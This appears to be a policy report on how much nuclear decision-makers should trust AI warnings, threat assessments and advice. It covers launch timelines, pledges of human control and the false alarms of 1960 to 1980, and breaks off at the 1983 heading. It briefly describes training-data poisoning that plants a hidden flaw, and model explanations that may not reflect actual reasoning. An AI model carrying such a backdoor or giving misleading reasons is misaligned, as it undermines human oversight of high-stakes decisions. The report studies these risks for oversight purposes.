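# Decision-makers' trust in AI advice on nuclear deterrence

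## Nuclear warning, deterrence and the kinds of advice a machine can give

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable nuclear retaliation. It depends on judgement as well as weapons, because someone has to work out whether missiles are in the air, what the other side intends and how to respond. Computers have helped to detect incoming aircraft and missiles since the 1950s. Armed forces are now considering giving more of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from data. Presidents, commanders and their staffs may therefore have to decide how far to rely on a machine's warning, its estimate of an enemy's intentions or its recommended response.

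### Retaliation and the time it allows

A threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack only if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing it, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. American nuclear forces differ a good deal in how well they would survive an attack. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Bombers sit at known air bases but can leave if the warning comes early enough. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in fixed silos and cannot be moved. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) therefore expect time pressure to arise mainly over the ICBMs.

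Retaliation also needs people to receive the warning and pass on the order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns and directs its nuclear forces. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, the American system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can ever use them without that order. Faster machinery helps the weapons work when ordered, but it can make use without an order more likely if it speeds up a mistake.

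Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy the missiles in their silos. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. In a 1968 history, the Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and ICBMs, judged firing on warning "the best military answer" to the threat that Soviet submarine missiles posed to the silos. The National Security Archive (2019) published that passage along with records from the Carter and Reagan years, when launch on warning entered the American war plan. Successive administrations have kept the option, though Chambers and colleagues report a policy of not relying on it. Hays adds that Washington deliberately leaves its intended response unclear, so an attacker cannot count on finding the missiles still in their silos. The US Defense Department judges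 that China is also moving toward launch on warning.

An ICBM needs less than thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit organisation. Its analysis allows two minutes for the American launch procedure for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes to notice the attack, check it, reach the president and decide. The president would have less than 10 minutes of that time to take in the information, review the options and choose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Missiles from an attacking submarine could arrive far sooner, with only minutes of warning, according to Hays. If the submarine is close to its target, there may be no time for a launch-on-warning decision at all.

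### The path of one warning

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) reconstructed minute by minute what would follow a Russian launch. Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, published the timeline, and the timings are Blair's own, not official. The timeline includes the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

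| Minutes after launch | What happens | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and transmits the data to the warning centres | Machine |
| 4 | Watch officers at NORAD and Strategic Command report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | Person, using machine output |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect advisers to a conference | Person |
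| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one | Person |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | Machine, with officers confirming |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Person |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the order | Person |
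| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and launch the ICBMs | Person |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

On these timings the president gets one minute of briefing and about seven minutes to decide. American procedure requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, before officials treat a signal as a real threat. But the radars pick up the missiles only after the briefing, so a president could begin weighing a response on satellite data alone. Hays thinks indications from the present satellites might be enough by themselves to wake the president.

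Chambers and colleagues dispute the common view that the process runs straight from warning to launch. In their account, officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, and a launch is possible but not the expected result. Human analysts weigh the sensor data against the state of international affairs, so they are more suspicious of a reported massive attack in a quiet week than in the middle of a war. Advisers can confer before involving the president and can drop the matter if the alarm turns out to be false; the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended before they reached a presidential decision. The time available to question a machine's output depends largely on the president's aim. If the aim is to launch before impact, Blair's timeline applies and there is hardly any time. A president who is content to rely on the submarines can wait for radar confirmation,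 or even until warheads explode.

The early part of this path has been automated for decades. Hays traces this automation to SAGE, an air-defence network of the 1950s whose computers processed radar data and tracked aircraft. The first missile-warning radars filtered their cluttered returns automatically, and the satellites of the 1970s could pick out the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust from the background. A machine has therefore already selected what a watch officer sees on the screen. People still rate the warning, brief the president, choose the response and authenticate the order.

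Newer software would mostly sit between the sensors and the decision. A decision-support system sorts information, estimates outcomes or recommends actions, and leaves the choice to a person. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues expected that in the most hurried cases a president would learn of the attack by voice or video call, and noted that the Air Force was leading work on a tool to present the situation better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Shanahan worries more about adjacent systems, such as intelligence tools whose products feed the same briefings. A leader could then depend on AI without knowing it, even where the government has promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons.

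### Detection, threat assessment and advice

A machine can contribute to a nuclear decision by detecting an event, assessing a threat or advising on a response. These outputs may look much the same on a screen, but they fail in different ways, and a leader needs a different kind of evidence to decide whether to believe each one.

Detection concerns whether something has happened. An example is the output "missiles have left a Russian silo field and are heading for Montana", which officials would call an attack warning. They would soon learn whether it was true. If working radars find nothing along the predicted track, the output is probably wrong, and if the arrival time passes and nothing lands, it is certainly wrong. Engineers can also test a detector in peacetime on ordinary rocket launches, where they know the right answer.

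A threat assessment is a judgement of what an adversary can do and intends to do. Hays sketches a crisis in Europe in which Russia disperses its mobile missiles and moves nuclear-capable aircraft closer to the front. American satellites pick up ambiguous heat signatures, but nobody has launched anything. Suppose a machine concludes from this that Russia intends to strike within a day. The conclusion could be false even if every observation behind it were accurate, because a government that fears an attack also disperses its missiles to protect them.

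It is hard even to say what would show such an assessment to be wrong. A day without an attack counts against it only weakly, because Russian leaders may have intended to strike and then changed their minds, or deterrence may have worked. An attack would not fully confirm it either if the United States had meanwhile raised its own alert and frightened Russia into striking first. The best evidence would be a record of what the Russian leadership had decided, which usually emerges years later, if at all. Chambers and colleagues write that the United States might get explicit warning that an adversary is about to use nuclear weapons, but that in other cases intelligence about intent would be "far more ambiguous".

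Advice involves a judgment about what to do as well as about the facts, so "launch the threatened ICBMs now" could be bad advice even if the detection behind it were perfect. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on a small number of silos and see little reason to rush to fire the targeted missiles, since hundreds of other ICBMs would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. Advice to wait can also be wrong. Chambers and colleagues count it as a miscalculation if a president holds back from a strike that would have prevented further nuclear attacks.

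An adviser can show that such a recommendation is wrong by finding a false premise (the missiles would have survived), an option it left out, or a conflict with what the president wants to achieve. The outcome is only limited evidence of whether the recommendation was right, because nobody sees what the other response would have led to. Some disagreement may remain even when the facts are agreed, since two leaders could accept the same forecast of casualties and still differ on which risk to take.

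Good performance at one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence of good performance at another. Language models, programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of it, increase the danger of confusing these jobs. A model could combine the launch report, the interpretation of Russian intentions and the recommended strike in one fluent paragraph, and the reader would have to work out which statements radar can check.

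### Reliance and trust

Reliance is how much a person's decision changes because of a machine's output. It can differ from stated trust, because people can say they trust a system and then ignore it, or complain about it and still follow its recommendations. Suppose a watch officer puts the chance of a real attack at 20 per cent, sees a machine's estimate of 80 per cent and moves to 50. The officer has moved halfway to the machine's figure. A colleague who praises the system but stays at 20 after seeing the same estimate has not relied on it.

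Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence that should have led the person to reject it. For example, an officer might report high confidence in an attack because the software does, even though working radars that should see the missiles detect nothing. Shanahan uses the term more broadly, for a tendency to trust machines too much, especially under time pressure and stress. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging a particular case because it distinguishes automation bias from the possibly reasonable error of following a false alarm when there is no other evidence.

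Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is more reliable than the alternative. A planner might discard a program's estimate of how many bombers would survive an attack and use the staff's figure, although the program's estimates had been more accurate in every past exercise.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand, so neither more trust nor more scepticism is an improvement in itself. A classifier might be right about rocket exhaust 99 times in 100 at night but only 60 times in 100 when sunlight reflects off high cloud. A well-calibrated officer would rely on it heavily at night and ask for a second source when clouds are reflecting sunlight. The same officer would want separate evidence before believing anything the system produced about Russian intentions.

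### Who the decision-makers are

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, but many other people shape what the president sees, and they count as decision-makers here too. Watch officers have a few minutes to judge a detection. Commanders turn that detection into a briefing, usually with a recommendation. Planners prepare the options long before a crisis and can spend weeks questioning a model's assumptions. Legislators vote on funding and rules for the systems, and may never see what the systems produce.

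Researchers can reach some of these people much more easily than others. Legislators sometimes answer surveys, and officers and civilian specialists take part in war games. Many experiments on trust in machines use students or members of the public. Researchers cannot study the president and the watch officers in a real alert, and much of what they would do is classified.

The groups also differ in experience. Chambers and colleagues found that most people likely to take part in a presidential nuclear decision had minimal exposure to the process, because regular training mainly reaches those who work on nuclear weapons full time. A watch officer knows the sensors from daily use and may have learned where they go wrong, while a cabinet secretary could see their output for the first time during a crisis. Results from an experiment on one group may therefore not apply to the other.

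## Which jobs officials would give a machine

Seven nuclear-armed states have said in one form or another that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. They have said much less about the work that comes before a launch order, such as maintaining equipment, processing sensor data, judging what an enemy intends and drawing up responses. Most of the detailed views come from the United States, several of them from former officials.

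### Strategic Command's case for decision support

In August 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who had led US Strategic Command since December 2022, told reporters that American strategic forces prohibit using AI to authorise nuclear operations, and that China and Russia may have no such rule (The Washington Times, 2024). He thought AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data.

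In his keynote address to the 2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference on 28 October, Cotton told military technology specialists that his command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations in which time is short. He argued that AI would inform leaders faster, but said "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

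Much of the speech was about more routine problems with the command's data, which come in incompatible formats and are still partly entered by hand. New systems also take a long time to get authority to operate. Senior leaders could therefore receive contradictory information or lack information that another office already has. Cotton wanted software to take over the manual entry and to analyse and display the data. Even a commander who would never accept a machine's opinion of an enemy might want software for these tasks.

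Cotton also asked for research into the risks that effects would cascade from one AI model to others, that models would behave unexpectedly, and that AI would enter nuclear decisions indirectly. Shanahan shares that last worry about intelligence products that feed a leader's briefing. Cotton, the head of the nuclear forces, was asking for more AI but regarded its side effects as an open question.

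Three weeks later he told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that his command had no WOPR, the computer that controls American nuclear weapons in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He wanted AI to process data about the weapons more efficiently and people to decide what to do with those weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*. He also described a team that analyses the risk that deterrence will fail. He took its results to the secretary of defense in person once a week, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). Even a program that only sorted data for that team would contribute to a judgement about enemy intentions.

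Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken in more general terms. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation in 2025, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he agreed that only the president should authorise or terminate nuclear use. He also wanted to make missile warnings more accurate by feeding data from a wider range of sensors into the warning system. On taking command he talked of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", a phrase that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) traces to Cotton's push for AI. The phrase could cover anything from a clearer radar picture to a recommended strike.

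In 2026 Correll told the command's annual Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers and modernising NC3 (Salem, *STRATCOM*). That August he listed AI among the technologies that spread a war's effects far beyond the battlefield (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026).

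Outsiders have found few written rules behind these plans. Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to put AI into NC3. Futurism, which relayed the interview, also quoted a senior official who affirmed human control in a single sentence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan leaves open how its policies apply to nuclear command, according to analysts at RSIS, a Singapore institute, whom the Irregular Warfare Center cites. Classified guidance may exist.

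### Maintenance and cyber defence

CSIS held the most direct public debate about these jobs on 24 January 2025. The motion in the transcript, *PONI Live Debate* (2025), was that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. Sarah Mineiro spoke for it and Paul Scharre against. Mineiro had worked at the Pentagon, for the House Armed Services Committee and at the defence company Anduril. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had led the Pentagon working group that set policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. Mineiro admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate, and the two agreed on a fair amount.

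They agreed most easily about engineering. Mineiro pointed out that AI already helps to design the computer chips in NC3 equipment, and Scharre called that a sensible use. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible gains in predictive maintenance, where software estimates when a part will fail so that crews can replace it first. Scharre also accepts autopilots, because taking off and landing are repeatable tasks with good data, and they are the same in peace and war, so testers can learn what they need to know in peacetime.

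Scharre would also accept simple automated checks. In 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and unknowingly flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, suggested that an automatic alert would have been a useful reminder. Scharre agreed that such a check could help. He objects when a system is too complicated for its operators to understand.

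Cyber defence is harder to classify. Cotton and Correll both want stronger protection for NC3, but new software can give an attacker a new way in. PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project* quotes Wolfsthal telling Wired that automating parts of the system would create vulnerabilities for an adversary to exploit. Scharre described one such attack, in which an enemy corrupts a system's training data and the system behaves normally until the enemy exploits the hidden flaw.

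The Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that a government could then mistake a cyberattack on conventional operations for an attack on its nuclear arsenal. Misconfigured software for conventional operations could lead to accidental nuclear use. So a maintenance or security program is a low-risk use of AI only if its failures cannot spread to the warning and command links.

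### Sensor data

Chris McGuire, who handled US–Russian nuclear arms control at the State Department and later worked at the White House, thinks people misstate the case for human control when they demand "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he called that demand "profoundly wrong" because AI would greatly benefit early warning and detection. He wants humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

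Sources disagree about whether nuclear systems already use AI. Mineiro said that missile-warning systems use it to process signals and analyse data. The Wired reporter who met about a dozen nuclear experts in Chicago wrote in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that they thought combining AI with nuclear weapons was inevitable and probably under way. However, Breaking Defense described nuclear command and control as off limits to the Pentagon's AI experiments, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that militaries are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions.

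Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. Mineiro used one from US law that covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Filtering software from the 1970s might well qualify. A claim that AI is or is not in NC3 is therefore of little use without the name of the program and a description of what it does.

Mineiro's main argument for the motion was that if software recognised a launch and worked out the flight path sooner, the president would have more of the 25 to 30 minutes left to think. On Blair's timeline, saving two of the watch officers' three minutes would lengthen the president's seven-minute deliberation by more than a quarter. But the ground radars would not detect the missile any earlier, so the president would spend the extra time considering the same unconfirmed satellite report.

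Scharre welcomed anything that gives leaders more time but doubted that this would, because an earlier answer only adds to the confusion if leaders don't know whether to believe the algorithm. He also pointed to 2003, when the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its operators were nominally in control, he said, but did not understand what the system was doing.

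Scharre's deeper objection was that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a system on. A warning program could perform well for years, earn its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. Mineiro agreed that the data was lacking and wanted engineers to vet the software as thoroughly as possible before it was deployed. Scharre answered that self-driving cars had improved by driving on the same roads they were meant for, and had accidents along the way.

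This objection applies more to some parts of sensor processing than to others. Engineers can still test basic detection on ordinary rocket launches, but they cannot rehearse a real attack in which the enemy is also jamming the sensors and interfering with the software. Scharre also said in January 2025 that AI is terrible at adapting to novelty. Models have since become better at unfamiliar problems, but that improvement does not show how a warning system would behave under attack.

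### Threat assessment

Support for AI drops when the task is judging an adversary's intentions. Mineiro, who wanted more AI in NC3, praised software for finding patterns in huge quantities of data but conceded that it does not understand context. When Andrews asked her how rivals might see greater American use of AI, she said there was room for "real consternation" in applying it to how foreign leaders make decisions, and she did not defend machine estimates of enemy intentions.

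Scharre thought context would be decisive in a crisis. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected a computer's report of five incoming missiles, partly because he expected a real attack to be larger. The Arms Control Association considers language models in particular too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions.

An audience member asked whether Scharre would change his mind if AI could explain itself. He replied that a language model can already give reasons for its answer, but they may have little to do with how it arrived there, as also happens with people. He said his view would change if researchers could see inside the model and establish why it had reached a conclusion, but they were a long way from doing so. The difference between stated and actual reasons matters more in predicting an attack than in detecting one, because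 radar cannot confirm a claim that Moscow will strike tomorrow and an officer has to examine the reasoning instead.

Cotton's public statements leave this job ambiguous. He said AI would provide "actionable insights", which might mean a map of missile movements or a conclusion about why they moved. A map could help even an analyst who distrusts all machine judgement, while a conclusion would do part of the analyst's work.

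### Response options and launch

Mineiro also supported AI for modelling, war-gaming, exercises and force planning, and noted that the agency responsible for American warheads already uses supercomputers to simulate the effects of nuclear weapons. But in her rebuttal she ruled out what she called co-generation, in which a machine would help devise the response to an attack. Her position was therefore a good deal more cautious than her opening suggested, since that had excluded only the automated release of weapons.

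New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes the case she declined to make. It argues that a president with only minutes to decide cannot consider much beyond the prepared options, and that an AI tool might allow a more careful choice by estimating the military effect and civilian harm of several tailored alternatives. The essay concedes that a president with experienced advisers and days to think might still do better. It compares the tool with the present arrangement, which is the relevant comparison for launch on warning, but the argument is weaker for a president who is willing to wait.

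There also seems to be some demand for such a tool. Futurism reports second-hand that combatant commanders, the officers who run major US commands, wanted someone to bring them all the results of a war game during a crisis. This would link the planning that Mineiro supports to the crisis advice that she rejects. Suppose a program ranks forty strike options in March and the staff keep the top three. In October an attack warning arrives, and the president chooses from those three. Although no AI runs during the crisis, the program's earlier ranking has limited the president's options.

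Nearly all the Americans, including Cotton, McGuire, Shanahan and both debaters, would leave the final launch decision to a person, although a few analysts have proposed automatic retaliation. How much control that person has depends on the wording. A person *in* the loop must select and authorise the target, under a definition that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012. A person *on* the loop can stop the system, but it can act without their approval. Mineiro's opening exception was for automated release with humans "not on the loop", which, taken literally, would permit a system that launches unless somebody intervenes. She plainly didn't want that, since she later insisted that AI cannot replace human judgement, but a regulation with the same wording would allow it.

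### The promises of human control

The American promise at first seemed odd or unimportant to some officials. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. McGuire, who was at the White House that year, proposed a similar statement. He recalls in ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would hand such decisions to AI. He thinks the statement got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more pressing things to argue about. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, remembers a similar lack of interest among nuclear specialists, who were busy with late and expensive weapons programmes and couldn't see what AI changed.

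Several governments have since made their own promises. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Date | Who made the promise | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Nuclear weapons, through "human political control", whatever use strategic systems make of AI |
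| August 2022 | France, United Kingdom and United States, in a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
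| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act | The execution of the president's decisions, through positive human actions |
| November 2025 | China, arms control white paper | Relevant weapons systems, with people taking ultimate responsibility |
| February 2026 | India, at the Conference on Disarmament | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | United States, report to the NPT conference | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
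| 2026 | Russia, report to the NPT conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field |

The important difference between these texts is whether they include the word "informing". The promises that include it also cover the warning and the briefing that come before a decision. Congress mentioned only execution, and Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. The latest American text is slightly looser than its predecessor because it no longer refers to "all actions critical to" informing the president, which applied more clearly to every important step. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation, and the change may just be an editor's shortening.

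Vaddi says it took Washington a couple of years to get the Chinese sentence. He hesitates to call it an agreement, because the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. He also notes that it is much simpler than the American promise. Scharre called it a huge diplomatic win, but in a War on the Rocks article (2026) revisiting their 2024 article, he and Michael Depp described the sentence as modest progress and a valuable first step.

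Russia has taken a different line at the United Nations. In December 2024 it commented on General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which concerns AI in the military domain. It said that human control over weapons with AI is an important constraint and that the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define the phrase. This objection may be a convenient way to avoid limits, but it is also fair, since the states that use such language have not agreed on what it means. Pakistan, responding to the same resolution, supported meaningful human control and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

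France, Britain, Pakistan and the United States also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 military AI summit in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the 2022 language about informing and executing decisions. France cited its 2022 commitment again in its report for the 2026 NPT conference.

These Chinese, Russian, British and French statements do not specify which jobs an AI system may do. The British one even allows for "any use of AI in our strategic systems", provided that political control remains. AI Frontiers points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up such decisions. That is a reason to doubt that Beijing would automate the launch order, but it does not rule out using AI to prepare the chairman's briefing. If China is moving toward launch on warning,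 as the US Defense Department believes, the chairman will depend heavily on that briefing.

### Advice behind a human decision

Suppose a program combines satellite data with intelligence reports and estimates a 95 per cent chance of an attack. It lists two retaliatory strikes as options but leaves out waiting. The president reads the summary and orders the smaller strike, and the crews carry it out.

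This satisfies the Biden–Xi sentence, because a human decided, and is compatible with the principle Congress endorsed, because people executed the order. Whether it breaks the 2022 promise depends on what a person has to do to be in the loop when a machine informs the president. The Defense Department's 2012 definition is about authorising a weapon to engage a target, so it is little help to an officer reading an estimate. Being in the loop might require the officer to check the 95 per cent against another source, or only to be in the room.

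Accountability for the advice is also uncertain. Mineiro argued that it always returns to the person who makes the decision. The moderator, Heather Williams of CSIS, asked whether investigators could always trace responsibility if AI had contributed to that decision and something went wrong. Mineiro said they could not always do so. Investigators would know who gave the order, but they might not know whose error had made it seem necessary.

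A president's control over a nuclear decision made with AI advice depends on whether the president, or somebody the president trusts, can challenge the advice in the time available. Scharre argues more broadly that a government which puts AI into nuclear decision-making cedes judgement to the machine even if it keeps a human in the loop. As a general rule this goes too far, because human staff also select the facts and limit the options, and nobody thinks a president has lost control because a general wrote the briefing. But a general can say which report an estimate is based on and how the staff disagreed. If the AI's users can't find out the same things about its output, the president has less control over the decision than signing the order suggests.

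The promises also don't cover some uses of AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk in their own right. For example, if AI made it possible to find missile submarines at sea, it could weaken a state's second-strike capability without affecting anyone's nuclear command, control and communications systems.

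Proposals to close these gaps now focus on putting the political principle of human launch authority into practice. *AI and Nuclear Command*, in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, argues that the principle will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn it into operational safeguards. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* lists what is missing: agreed definitions, rules of conduct and mechanisms for accountability. The nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on any of these.

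Scharre would start with internal guidance that limits how the armed forces may use AI. For military systems in general, he would ask how much damage a failure could do before a person could understand it and step in. Cotton wanted everyone who uses these tools to be able to account for their risks and notice unexpected behaviour. A rule based on these ideas would have to be precise enough for an officer to know when somebody had broken it. For example, it might require every machine-generated estimate in a presidential briefing to carry a label and the name of an officer who has checked it against separate evidence.

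The United States could adopt a labelling rule alone, and its own leaders would benefit whatever Russia or China did. Reassuring a rival is harder because governments keep their military uses of AI secret, as Vaddi notes. Lin includes the difficulty of international verification among the five principles he proposes for AI in nuclear forces. A labelling rule would also take time, since the check would have to fit into the watch officers' few minutes or use some of the president's.

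## Checking a machine's warning of attack

Officers can check an attack warning against a second source, but this takes time, and the second source may share the first one's fault. Officers had to make this check in four well-known false alarms between 1960 and 1983. None of the systems used machine learning, but each time a computer wrongly reported an attack and somebody needed a reason to disbelieve it.

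### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the warning's stated certainty as 99.9 per cent, a figure that writers often repeat.

The 99.9 per cent figure has poor archival support and is best treated as unverified. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites a formerly top-secret history of American warning systems, which the Institute for Defense Analyses produced in 1975. The Archive's account mentions the lunar echoes and an attack report that people quickly understood to be false, but it gives no percentage. Even if a screen did show the figure, it might have meant only that the radar had certainly detected something, which would have been correct because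 the radar was picking up echoes from the moon.

The usual story of who rejected the warning is no better documented. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, an officer named Slemon asked NORAD's intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, so Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the United States that day and called off the alert. If the exchange took place, it was a sensible check. Khrushchev's location was evidence independent of the radar, and it made an attack much less likely to begin with, although it could not show what the radar had detected.

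### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America, according to a posting by the National Security Archive. The same false attack appeared at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president aboard.

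The missiles on the display came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was testing the software, and the test was supposed to run on an offline backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force, but the simulated data reached the live display. After four months of tests and analysis, NORAD's commander still couldn't say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error (NORAD, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

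Simulations are designed to look like real attacks, so studying the screen closely would not have helped much. Evidence against the warning had to come from another source. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any incoming missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation.

The surviving accounts contain no numerical confidence for the 1979 warning, and they differ on what NORAD's officers believed. When Senator Gary Hart later asked why nobody had informed the president, NORAD's briefers told him that almost from the start their officers had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. But according to the later posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "attack was underway". The briefers were defending their command to a senator, which is a reason to be cautious about their version.

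Robert Gates, a former White House official, described in his memoirs a telephone call that may have come during this alarm or the next one. At three in the morning, William Odom woke his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom, his military assistant, called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

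The Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. Gates's explanation, a misplaced exercise tape, fits November. The hour fits June better, and so does the figure of 2,200, given how the equipment failed.

### The faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The display then cleared and showed 2,020 ICBMs, and six minutes after that a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, according to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which draws on declassified records.

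NORAD analysed the sensor data and sent the results to the other command posts. It also constantly sent them test messages to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages changed some zeros to twos at random. The resulting warning carried no statement of confidence. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper that Captain Victor Budura prepared for NORAD that July, no sensor had detected anything and NORAD's own system had generated no alarm level.

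Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check the warning themselves, at least for submarine missiles, because they also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that officers at all the command posts had decided within minutes that the warning was wrong. They had noticed that the sensors were reporting no missiles, that the missile numbers on their displays did not change as they would in a real attack, and that different command posts were seeing different numbers.

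They were much slower to stop the response. SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to start their engines two minutes after the first false missiles appeared. At 24 minutes, although NORAD had already assessed the information as false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. The conference set off further procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes. Three days later, NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration to look for the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

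Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people corrected the machine before anyone took an irrevocable step. They thought sending crews to the aircraft was prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape. Podvig is harsher and finds no good reason for the threat assessment conference. The senators are right that the United States was nowhere near launching missiles. But as Podvig points out, officers who had rejected the warning kept carrying out procedures it had triggered, which is a separate problem.

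NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other command posts, so engineers gave them a display that showed it and removed the missile counts from the test messages. SAC's duty officer used to have to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

GAO, the auditing office of Congress, judged in 1981 that the changes should prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 errors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might still cause another false alert. In 1985 GAO found that false events had continued. Podvig notes that the explanation for the 1980 errors was also incomplete, because a chip that inserts twos does not account for the six missiles displayed on 6 June or the 9,000 displayed during a brief episode on 28 May.

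### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

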